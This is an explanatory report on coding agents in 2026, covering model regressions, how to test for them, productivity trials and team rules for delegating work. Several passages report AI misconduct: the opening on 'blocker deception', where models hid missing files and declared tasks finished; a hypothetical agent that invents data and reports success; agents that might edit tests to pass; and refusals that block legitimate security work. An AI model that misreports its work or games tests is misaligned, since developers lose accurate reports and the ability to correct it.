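The best-documented recent regression is in how agents report on their work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception".

Suppose a developer asks an agent to load public holidays from a spreadsheet into the calendar program, but the spreadsheet is missing. The agent might fill in the holidays it knows and report that the import is finished. A less capable model that reported the missing file would be more useful, because the developer could then supply it.

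OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduced the omissions. A team that runs GPT-6.2 in another harness may need to write similar instructions itself. The regression was narrow. According to the system card's summary, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended. OpenAI also found that the new models were less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules), and it changed which high-risk requests they refuse, which could also block some legitimate security work.

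*OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers found other problems, including unproductive loops and tasks that the models declared finished too soon. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. These impressions fit the omissions in OpenAI's own tests, but they are weak evidence of a regression because nobody in these accounts ran the old and new models repeatedly on the same tasks.

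### When the same model gets worse

In spring 2026, many users complained that Claude Code had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes the company had made around the model.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because the model's reasoning sometimes took so long that the program seemed frozen. Users could change the setting, but most kept the new default. Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April.

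The second change was meant to save time when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, but a bug made it do so at every later turn. As the agent worked, it kept losing its record of why it had chosen its approach, so it seemed forgetful and repeated itself. The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

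The third was an instruction to keep messages between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100. Anthropic had tested it internally for weeks and seen no harm. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction after four days.

Anthropic had introduced that instruction on the same day it released Opus 4.7. A team that switched models that day and got worse code could easily have blamed the new model, although the instruction also hurt Opus 4.6.

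*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* finds that when an agent gets worse after a harness update, users usually blame the model instead. Some harnesses update themselves, so a developer may not notice the change. In the 35 releases of Qwen Code that the researchers tested, drops in quality most often accompanied changes to the code that communicates with the model or manages its context. Anthropic's memory bug was in the same part of the system. Every drop the researchers documented got past Qwen Code's automatic checks, which tested whether the harness's code worked, not how well the agent solved problems.

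A newer model can also do worse because the prompts were tuned to the old one. Anthropic starts adjusting Claude Code weeks before a new model's release, since each model behaves slightly differently. Teams also need to review their own instructions. If an old model tended to stop early, the team may have told it never to stop until every test passes. A more persistent model might follow that instruction by changing the tests.

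Faults in the systems that deliver a model's answers can also make those answers worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes a decline in the quality of Claude's answers in August and early September 2025 to three such faults. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that one sent some requests to the wrong servers, another put odd characters or broken code into answers, and the third made the system choose poorer responses too often. The routing fault affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour, on 31 August, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*.

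Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Users can't verify that, but the faults alone show that a model with the same name can give worse answers from one week to the next. In both years, the complaints at first looked like normal variation.

### Telling the causes apart

A team can check whether a newer model is worse at its work by running a fixed set of its own tasks and varying one thing at a time. Twenty past code changes are a reasonable start, each with the code from before the change and a reliable way to judge the result. The team should record the model, harness version, reasoning effort and instructions for every run, and turn off automatic updates during the comparison.

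| Possible cause | Comparison | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Repeat the task with the same model and harness | The task passes about as often as before |
| Serving fault | Repeat an earlier test with the same model, harness version and settings | Results fall although the team has changed nothing |
| Harness or prompts | Keep the model and switch between old and new versions of the harness or instructions | Results recover with one of the versions |
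| Model behaviour | Run both models in a minimal harness with the same short instructions | The new model does worse there too |

The two Claude incidents would have produced different results in these tests. The spring 2026 problems didn't affect Anthropic's API, the service through which other programs use its models. A team running Opus 4.6 through the API in a minimal harness should have seen normal results while Claude Code got worse. In 2025, the minimal harness could have received bad answers too, because the faults were in the systems that ran the models. Those faults were intermittent, so testing for a single afternoon might have missed them.

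OpenAI's instructions in Codex reduced the omissions, but that doesn't prove that a prompt caused them. The new models' behaviour had still changed, so the last comparison uses a harness with few instructions tuned to either model.

The team should also judge what the agent reports, because a test that checks only the finished code could miss the GPT-6.2 regression. One or two tasks should contain a deliberate obstacle, such as a missing spreadsheet, and the agent should pass them only if it mentions the obstacle.

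### How many runs does it take?

One run of each task is enough to reveal a large change in the overall score, but it is weak evidence about individual tasks. In Liu and Han's experiment, rerunning the same model in the same harness changed the outcome of about 13% of hard tasks. At that rate, rerunning an unchanged agent on 100 such tasks would change about 13 results, six or seven of them from pass to fail. The eight losses in the worked example could therefore be mostly chance. The overall gain of 15 tasks is much more convincing, because chance gains and losses largely cancel out and would rarely move the total by more than about seven.

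The number of runs needed depends on how small a fall the team wants to detect. A standard approximation is:

runs per task, for each version = 7.8 × v / (n × d²)

Here v is the share of outcomes that change on a rerun, n is the number of tasks and d is the fall in the average success rate. The 7.8 gives the test a 5% chance of reporting a change when the agent hasn't changed, and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of size d. The table uses 20 tasks and Liu and Han's 13%.

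| Fall in average success | Runs per task, each version | Total runs, both versions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percentage points | 2 | 80 |
| 10 points | about 5 | about 200 |
| 5 points | about 20 | about 800 |
| 3 points | about 57 | about 2,300 |

A team could therefore detect a serious decline with a few hundred runs. Detecting a fall of 3 points, roughly what Anthropic's word limits caused on one evaluation, would take more runs than most teams would pay for. Doubling the number of tasks halves the runs needed for each and covers more of the team's work. A team whose results vary more from run to run than Liu and Han's will need more runs.

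An agent's result on a single task is least predictable when it succeeds half the time. With one run before an update and one after, such an agent will pass and then fail a quarter of the time even if it hasn't changed. With five runs before and five after, it will go from five passes to five failures only about once in 1,000 tries (0.5^10). Five runs each time are therefore enough to confirm that a model has completely lost the ability to do a task.

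Partial losses take more runs to confirm. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) adapts a method that psychologists use to judge whether a patient has really changed. It runs each test item several times, then divides the change in the item's success rate by the standard error, a measure of how much that change would vary by chance. A result above 1.96 counts as reliable. If a task goes from 9 passes in 10 to 5 in 10, the standard error is about 0.18 and the result is 0.4 / 0.18, or about 2.2. That is just above the threshold, though with so few runs the approximation counts changes as reliable too easily. A team would need roughly 17 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 50% on one task.

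Testing 20 tasks this way will flag one on average even if nothing has changed, because each has a 5% chance of a false alarm. A team can save runs by first running every task five times, then repeating only the suspicious ones 20 times with each version. The team should judge the second round by its new runs alone, because it chose those tasks for their bad results in the first.

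## Do agents save developers time, and can developers tell in advance on which tasks?

An agent can complete a task and still take up more of a developer's time than it saves, because the developer has to write the instructions, wait, and check and fix the result. Agents probably save many developers time by now, but no controlled trial has measured how much time they save with the models of late 2026. Developers' own estimates are a poor substitute for such a trial, because in the best-known one, developers believed AI had made them faster when it had made them slower.

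### The trial that found a slowdown

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Each developer was asked to list real bugs and features to work on in a project they knew well. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the developers had contributed to them for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin flip determined whether the developer could use AI.

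One task was to fix a function in stdlib that splits text into sentences. Given "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!", it returned the extra exclamation marks as separate sentences. The developer expected the fix to take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. Because of the coin flip, the developer had to work without AI, and the fix took 24 minutes.

The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, though they could also work by hand. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

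The developers had forecast that AI would cut the time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. At that rate, a task that takes an hour by hand would take 48 minutes with AI, but it actually took 71. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine-learning experts 38%. Earlier experiments may have encouraged such forecasts. In one that Becker and colleagues cite, AI made developers 56% faster, but the task was to write a very basic web server from scratch.

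Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five:

- Developers overestimated AI, so they may have used it where it didn't help.
- They knew their projects so well that AI had little to add.
- The projects were large and complex.
- The AI's output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its work.
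- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge of the project, such as which odd-looking line has to stay because old data depends on it.

The overestimate matters most when developers decide what to delegate. Using AI was optional, so developers who could recognise the tasks it slowed down would have done those by hand, and the average slowdown should have been close to zero.

The evidence for the causes is only suggestive because it comes from small subsets of the tasks. The trial also covers work in which people have an unusual advantage over AI. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to new projects, unfamiliar code or later models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% time horizon was only about an hour.

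### The follow-up and the tasks it missed

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with the latest tools, when developers were taking up agents such as Claude Code and Codex. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results. The trial had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks across 143 repositories, including some smaller and newer projects.

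| Developers | Number | Time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning from the early-2025 trial | 10 | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| New recruits | 47 | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both intervals include zero, so these results alone don't establish that AI saved time. METR (2026) still thinks they probably understate the time saved, because developers kept many of the tasks AI helps with most out of the trial. In a survey, 30% to 50% of the developers said they had withheld some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Other developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI.

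Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI would cut the time by 5% on six of them and by 60% on the other four, for a total saving of 27%. If the developer withholds those four from the trial, the measured saving is 5%.

Some developers also dropped tasks after learning that they couldn't use AI, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to be done by hand. If people tend to drop the longest manual tasks, the remaining ones make working by hand look faster than it is. Agents also make time harder to record. A developer who starts an agent, does something else for 45 minutes and then spends 15 minutes checking the result might report an hour of work instead of 15 minutes.

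METR contributed to the problem by cutting developers' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave them less reason to put up with working without AI. Another flaw may have exaggerated AI's benefit rather than hidden it. Some developers said the quality of their finished work differed depending on whether they could use AI. If it was worse with AI, part of the measured saving came from less careful work.

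According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), new data suggest that recent models speed developers up materially. That conclusion is plausible, but it relies on interviews and the likely direction of the bias as much as on the measured times. METR calls the data very weak evidence for the size of the change since early 2025. It also thinks that a minority of tasks and developers are missing from the data, which limits how far the true figure can be from the estimate.

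### Can developers pick the tasks where AI helps?

Developers can tell a long task from a short one. In the early-2025 trial, the correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.59 for tasks without AI and 0.64 for tasks with it, where 1 is a perfect correlation. But knowing that a task is long isn't enough to know whether AI will shorten it. Developers may not learn this from experience either, because they do each task only once, with or without AI, and never see how long the other way would have taken.

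Familiarity with the work may be a better guide. AI slowed developers in that trial more on the kinds of task they knew well and on those they could do from memory. One developer, who was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when code changes) for the first time, estimated that the job would have taken three hours longer without AI. Another, who maintained a very specialised part of a project, thought an agent had no chance of doing better there. This fits the common advice to use agents for unfamiliar work, although developers are also less likely to notice an agent's mistakes in code they don't know.

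The most direct test of whether developers can predict the benefit uses the follow-up's public data. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) grouped tasks by the forecasts developers had made before each coin flip. TFD estimated a time saving of 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, 5% on the other tasks, and 6% across the whole sample.

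So developers may correctly predict that AI will save time but greatly overestimate how much. Suppose a developer expects a task to take three hours by hand and two with AI, a saving of a third. If the three-hour estimate is right, a 12% saving would be about 22 minutes instead of 60.

Even that is uncertain. TFD gave no confidence intervals and chose the one-hour threshold after trying others, partly because it produced a larger difference. METR's interval for the new recruits alone spans 24 percentage points, so a 7-point gap between two groups of tasks could easily be due to chance. Tasks on which AI might save an hour also tend to be long, and AI may simply have helped more with longer tasks. But developers withheld many of the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, and including those might have shown that developers were better at predicting.

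TFD also estimated how much the saving varied between developers, and the largest was 25%. To adjust roughly for the missing work, TFD then assumed that half of all tasks and developers were missing and that AI helped much more in that half, which raised the overall saving to 20%. TFD chose assumptions that favoured a large saving and doesn't present 20% as a best guess.

### Estimates from finished work

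Researchers can avoid asking people to give up AI by estimating how long finished work would have taken without it. In an exploratory study, METR (2026) collected 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff in January 2026, shortly before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. METR had GPT-5 estimate, from summaries of the sessions, how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful parts. It then divided this estimate by the time the person had spent.

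The results for each person ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times as fast. The person with the highest figure ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others rarely ran more than one. Running several agents at once could be a real advantage that METR's trials didn't measure because they treated tasks one at a time.

METR regards the figures as soft upper bounds. GPT-5's estimates of how long the work would take by hand were usually higher than people's own, though METR could compare them on only 34 samples. The method also counts only ten-minute periods in which the person typed a message, so half an hour of reading the agent's code without typing isn't counted as time spent. Finally, the figures cover only work that people chose to give to Claude Code, so the speedup across all their work can be lower. For example, someone who works four times as fast for half the day and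 at normal speed for the other half gets 2.5 times as much done overall.

Epoch AI applied a similar method to the public code of OpenAI's Codex. It used three models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to estimate how long each merged pull request would have taken by hand. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the core contributors' working days contained work that would have taken more than 24 hours by hand, compared with 2% a year earlier. The 2% represents only two days out of 101, but the share was also low at the end of 2025, at 1%. Nobody can do more than 24 hours of manual work in a day, so at least some of the work on those days must have been sped up. Epoch AI still calls the estimates an upper bound on time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

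### Faster work and more valuable work

People take on different work once they have agents, and saving a lot of time on that work can be worth little. METR's staff checked eight pull requests in the transcript study and wouldn't have done three or four of them without AI. Those three or four accounted for about 47% of the time that all eight would have taken by hand. METR calls these "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick. For example, a developer might have an agent build an elaborate dashboard to show the calendar program's test results, when nobody would have spent a week building one before.

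METR (2026) distinguishes three measures of AI's benefit, two of speed and one of value. The first compares the time needed, with and without AI, for the tasks people did before they had it. The second makes the same comparison for the tasks they do now, and the third compares the value of what they produce with and without AI.

In METR's example, an engineer writes four documents and four pull requests in an eight-hour day, spending an hour on each. AI then halves the time for a pull request, and the engineer writes four documents and eight pull requests a day. The old day's work would now take six hours, so the benefit on old tasks is 8/6, or 33%. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours by hand, so the benefit on new tasks is 12/8, or 50%.

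The gain in value lies in between, because extra pull requests are worth less without documents to go with them. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or 41%. The three measures move much further apart when AI speeds up one kind of work a lot:

| Effect of AI | Benefit on old tasks | Gain in value | Benefit on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests take half an hour instead of one | 33% | 41% | 50% |
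| Pull requests take one hour instead of five | 67% | 124% | 200% |

This order holds only if people know where AI helps and divide their time accordingly. The early-2025 trial suggests they often don't. A developer who uses an agent for work it slows down, or who spends the afternoon on dashboards, can gain less value than you would expect from the old tasks alone.

People report larger gains in speed than in value. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, half of whom regularly used Claude Code. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median answers to three questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Even the value estimates may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. METR could see published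 work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

Some of the benefit of agents is that developers do the same job more thoroughly. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, studied 669 developers before and after agents arrived in their projects, and compared them with 228 developers in projects without agents. After adoption, developers' descriptions of their pull requests were 77% longer and they did somewhat more testing, while their coding effort stayed about the same. Longer descriptions may help reviewers, which measuring only developers' time would miss, but they take reviewers longer to read without helping them if an agent has merely padded the text.

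### More code than finished software

Three studies compare how much people start or write with how much they finish. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub as they adopted autocomplete and then agents, including Copilot, Claude and Codex, and matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records from 718 companies up to March 2026 and compared companies that adopted AI tools at different times. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a randomised trial that gave 400 researchers access to Claude Code for two months and followed them for six.

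| Study | Started or written | Finished |
|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes) | 30% more software releases |
| Chen and Stratton, agents only | 30% more lines of code, 23% more pull requests | No significant rise in completed issues |
| Anthropic | 14% more research projects | No more papers submitted or posted |

The gap appears in all three studies, although they cover very different people and outcomes. Chen and Stratton can rule out a rise of more than 12% in completed issues, and they found no sign that the issues had become longer. They attribute the gap for agents to a bottleneck in code review. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps there had generally risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not.

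Agents could still save time on individual tasks despite these results. A developer can write a change in half the time and then wait for a reviewer, and six months is a short time for a social scientist to finish a paper. The two studies of software end too early to cover Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, and neither measures the quality of the finished software.

Anthropic's trial has an advantage over METR's follow-up because it randomly assigned people rather than tasks, so nobody could withhold individual tasks. It also shows why comparing people who choose AI with people who don't can mislead. Researchers who had already adopted agents on their own produced more research than those who hadn't, but giving agents to others at random didn't lead to more papers within six months. The early adopters may have been more productive to begin with, or may have had more time to learn. The participants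 weren't professional developers, so the result is weak evidence of how much faster a software team would work.

Agents can also save time at first but add work later. *Agentic Much?* (2026) cites a study of projects that adopted Cursor. Work sped up during the first two months, while code complexity and warnings from automatic checks kept rising. A trial that times each task until its code is merged would miss the extra hours of dealing with that complexity later.

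How much of the extra code is useful matters most at the AI companies, where the reported increases are largest. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) estimates what this means for a researcher's total output with a standard economic formula:

increase in output = M^β

Here M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If coding took half their time and AI sped up nothing else, output rose by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Kwa then corrects for AI writing longer code for the same purpose. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers with AI wrote roughly 1.8 times as much code per task, though the interval was wide. With that correction and a smaller speed-up for important code, the estimate falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa's central guess is 2.5,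 and others at METR disagree with it.

Demirer and colleagues' results are a reason to prefer the lower figures. They estimate that extra code is a very poor substitute for the human work that follows it. If that were equally true at Anthropic, an eightfold rise in equally useful code would require, under Kwa's model, that AI had made coding more than 100 times as fast. The comparison is rough because the two models divide the work differently. A simpler explanation for the rise is that many of the new lines do the same thing at greater length, or do things that nobody needed much.

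## Why do teams struggle to settle rules for where to use agents?

Teams usually base their rules about where to use agents on what worked with the models they had tried at the time. New models make that experience out of date within months. Even before then, colleagues disagree about what agents do well because they have used different models on different code. People also discover some of an agent's mistakes only long after they have formed an opinion of it.

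### How fast a rule about task length goes out of date

A team that started using GPT-5 in August 2025 might have decided not to give agents any task that would take a person more than three and a half hours. That is about GPT-5's 50% horizon on METR's January 2026 suite, so the limit would have excluded tasks that GPT-5 would fail more than half the time. The table applies the same limit to three later releases, using METR's formula and the β of 0.86 from the earlier worked example.

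| Model | 50% time horizon | Predicted success on a 3.5-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 74% |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 40 hours | 89% |

By the last row, the team is doing every task between 3.5 and 40 hours by hand, although an agent would probably finish most of them. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is rough and comes from a newer set of tasks, but the limit would be far too strict even if that figure were badly off. If the task length agents can handle doubles every 3.6 months, a fixed limit is half what it should be after one doubling and a tenth after a year. A team that reviews its rules once a year will spend most of the year with a limit that is several times too strict.

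The limit is much lower for a team that wants an 80% success rate. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's 80% horizon for GPT-5 as 25 minutes, only 5 minutes longer than for the best earlier models. METR estimates about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6, released six months after GPT-5, but some of that increase comes from METR changing its tasks.

A strict rule may last longer in everyday work than these benchmarks suggest. In OpenAI's own work, the implied 80% horizon hardly changed between March and October 2026. So a team can't tell from a published trend how fast its own rule is going out of date.

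Building expected progress into the rule is also hard. The long-run trend pointed to a horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra's January 2026 forecast allowed for faster growth than that, but it soon looked much too low. A team also can't simply loosen its rule with every release, because a new model can be worse at some tasks than the one it replaces.

### How people decide what to delegate

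In *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) describes how its staff decided where to use agents. In August 2025 it surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. It also analysed 200,000 Claude Code transcripts from February and August 2025. The best models available to the staff were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.

People delegated work that was easy to check, separate from the rest of the project, or boring, as well as work that didn't need good code, such as a script they would soon throw away. They did the high-level planning themselves and made the design decisions that depended on taste or knowledge of the organisation. One person rarely used Claude for anything that would take less than ten minutes, and another found that explaining to Claude how the team's code worked could take longer than doing the job.

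These criteria depend on the person as much as on the task. If the calendar program's date functions have a bug, the developer who wrote them can easily check an agent's fix but could also write one quickly by hand. A colleague who has never seen the code would save more time with an agent but might miss a mistake. Anthropic's staff disagreed about which kind of work to give Claude. Some used it mostly outside their expertise, while others preferred to use it for familiar work because they could verify the result.

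Many of the staff called the limit of what they would delegate a "moving target", and the transcripts fit that description. Between February and August, the share that involved designing or planning code rose from 1.0% to 9.9%, and the share involving new features rose from 14.3% to 36.9%. These are shares of a sample, so they don't show how much the total amount of each kind of work grew. Over the same period, the average length of Claude's longest run of actions without human input roughly doubled, from 9.8 to 21.2 actions.

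More than half the respondents said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work, although they used Claude in 59% of it on average. So most use fell between handing a task over and doing it by hand, which a list of permitted and forbidden tasks would not cover. The respondents were Anthropic employees who answered under their own names, which may have made them more positive about Claude. The models have changed a great deal since then, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of what agents did for OpenAI's researchers in August 2026.

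### Colleagues with different evidence

People in the same company can use agents for very different work. Anthropic found that building new features made up 54.6% of its pretraining team's use of Claude Code, and much of that was extra experiments. Understanding code made up 48.9% of the security team's use, and debugging made up 51.5% of non-technical staff's. A researcher whose experiments usually work has good reason to trust agents, but that success is weak evidence of how well agents would handle changes to a billing system.

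How well an agent works also depends on the code base. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. Interviewees said AI missed important context more often in old code bases, where it couldn't always tell which patterns the team still wanted. One worked in repositories with more than 20,000 projects, where an agent may never find the project that shows how to do the job.

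Colleagues may also be judging different models. In Liu and Han's tests, Opus 5.5 passed more than three times as many hard tasks as a self-hosted Qwen model in the same harness. Two developers using different models could therefore give conflicting but accurate reports of how often "the agent" succeeds.

Team members can reach different conclusions about an agent by chance alone. Suppose each person tries the same model on four similar tasks, and its success rate is 50%. Each has about a 31% chance of seeing at most one success, and the same chance of seeing at least three. In a team of ten, roughly three people will think the agent is poor and three will think it is good. Pooling all 40 results would settle the disagreement, but only if the team records failures as carefully as successes.

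### Late failures and missing comparisons

Teams notice some failures too late to consider them when setting rules for agents. An interviewee in Newman and colleagues' study described an AI-written change that fixed one problem in an email product but introduced a fault that affected how nearly everyone viewed their mail. The team noticed the fault only after the change was in the codebase.

Messy code can take even longer to cause trouble. At the recent rate, the leading models' horizon roughly triples in six months, so a team that discovers a fault six months after merging it may no longer use the model that wrote it. The team could set a strict rule that the newer model doesn't need, or wrongly assume that the newer model has solved the problem.

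Few teams know what would have happened without agents. In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude was raising their productivity by 50%, and recalled a gain of 20% a year earlier. Memory is a poor basis for such a comparison, and the developers in METR's first trial misjudged the effect of AI even on tasks they had just finished.

Anthropic also saw merged pull requests per engineer rise by 67% when its engineering organisation adopted Claude Code. But staff estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work wouldn't have happened otherwise, so some of the extra merges may have been for work that mattered less. A team could get better evidence by choosing a few tasks at random to do by hand. When METR tried this on a larger scale, many developers withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

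### Do written instructions help?

Many teams write their conventions in an instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads at the start of every session. A typical file contains the commands for building and testing the program, the team's coding style, and limits on what the agent may change.

These files haven't clearly made agents more successful. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 Python repositories, with the developers' own file, with an AI-generated file, and with no file. Compared with having no file, success rates were 2.4% higher on average with the developers' files and 2% lower with the generated ones, but neither difference was significant. The agents followed the files' instructions and explored and tested more as a result, which helped raise the cost by more than 20% on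 average.

A smaller study of three Python repositories, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), found no improvement in correctness either, though it could rule out only gains larger than 10 to 15 percentage points. One way of supplying the instructions did reduce unnecessary runs of the full test suite.

Both studies measured correctness with tests, which can't detect most style violations. Maintainers reject code for these violations, so an instruction file might make a change easier to merge without raising the agent's test score. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting the files to requirements that the agent wouldn't find elsewhere, such as an unusual convention.

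An outdated instruction can do more harm than a missing one. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects whose instruction files contradicted the existing code. In one project, the instruction was to report messages with a simple print command, but every module used a logging system. Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 5.5) and Codex (running GPT-6 Sol) then added a feature to each project.

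The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still usually followed the file. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests failed in 17 of those. Xu and Wu attribute this to training agents to give instructions priority over text they read through their tools. That training protects agents from malicious commands hidden in files and web pages.

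Xu and Wu added one sentence to the user's instructions, telling the agent to follow the existing code when the file and the code disagreed. This raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4% and stopped the rewrites. But the file was the outdated source in every project they tested. If a team has just adopted a new convention and most of its code still follows the old one, the same sentence could make agents keep writing in the old style.

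Estimates of how often teams revise these files vary widely. Xu and Wu cite a study of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of AI configuration files had never changed. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,387 files from 1,000 open-source repositories and found only one recorded modification for 40.4% of them. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a census of 22,854 popular repositories, which found that developers had edited four in five sets of instructions after creating them. The census may have found more editing because popular projects maintain their files better, and because a set of several files is more likely than a single file to have at least one edit.

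A project's instruction files can also differ from one another. Among the more popular repositories with instruction files that Shanto and colleagues studied, 42.2% kept them in more than one format, usually because different agents read different files. Of the 386 pairs of matching sections the researchers compared, 16.1% gave different guidance. In Dawarich, an application for tracking location history, one file specifies Prettier for checking JavaScript formatting and the other specifies Biome. Two developers on that project could see their agents behave differently and blame the models rather than the files.

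In the census, 74% of the instructions had no stated reason, which makes them hard to retire. If the calendar program's file forbids agents to edit the date functions, a newcomer can't tell whether an old model once broke them or whether customers' data depends on their odd behaviour. A better model would remove the first reason but not the second. Recording the reason and the model beside each restriction would take a few seconds and show the team what to test again.

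### What open-source projects have decided

Open-source projects have to write rules for strangers as well as colleagues. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) classified 281 policies from popular repositories and well-known organisations. Of these, 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code contributions and 14.9% forbid it. Most of the policies (67.3%) require a high level of human involvement, such as understanding and testing the code, and 43.4% hold the contributor responsible for the code. Nearly half require contributors to disclose their use of AI.

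Few of the rules that Hora and colleagues describe depend on the kind of programming task. Among the exceptions, two revisions banned AI from issues that maintainers had marked as easy and supplied with instructions, perhaps to save them for people who are learning. According to Rudra's *GCC Compiler Bans AI Code Contribution But Sensibly*, the compiler project GCC bans nearly all AI contributions but allows test cases and small, clearly marked contributions.

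A project's rules may depend more on how much time its reviewers have than on what agents can do. RedMonk's *The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source* finds that complete bans tend to cluster in low-level system software, where reviewers' time is scarcest. The design program FreeCAD adopted its rules after what its developers called an avalanche of AI-generated patches. The project accepts AI-assisted work only after a person has reviewed and validated it.

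These policies are new and already changing. Hora and colleagues traced the history of 92 dedicated policy files. Projects created 84 of them in 2026 and had revised 51% of the 92 by the time of the study. The NetBox project, which makes software for managing computer networks, replaced its ban on AI-generated pull requests with guidance for agents. The Linux kernel project stopped requiring contributors to name the model they had used, because its developers didn't want to give software companies free advertising. Other projects became stricter, and one forbade agents to interact with its repository at all.

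### When code arrives faster than people can review it

A rule can work well for one developer and fail when the whole team follows it. In a team of ten where everyone writes five pull requests a week, each person has about five to review. If one developer uses agents to write ten, everyone has about 5.5 to review. If all ten developers do the same, everyone has ten to review and can spend only half as long on each, so they review the code less carefully even if the agents' work is as good as before.

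Newman and colleagues found signs of this at the company they studied. Of the developers who had reviewed code before AI-assisted coding, 56% said it had become harder to keep up with the volume and 22% said it had become easier. The table shows how often they ran into particular problems compared with before. The remaining respondents saw no change.

| Experience during review | More often | Less often |
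|---|---|---|
| The pull request was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author couldn't explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to work faster | 42% | 13% |
| The description lacked necessary context | 20% | 47% |

The last row shows a benefit, since agents seem to write fuller descriptions. But reviewers can no longer rely as much on what they know about the author. One interviewee used to look less closely at the work of people who usually wrote good code, and now feels that every pull request needs as much scrutiny as an intern's once did.

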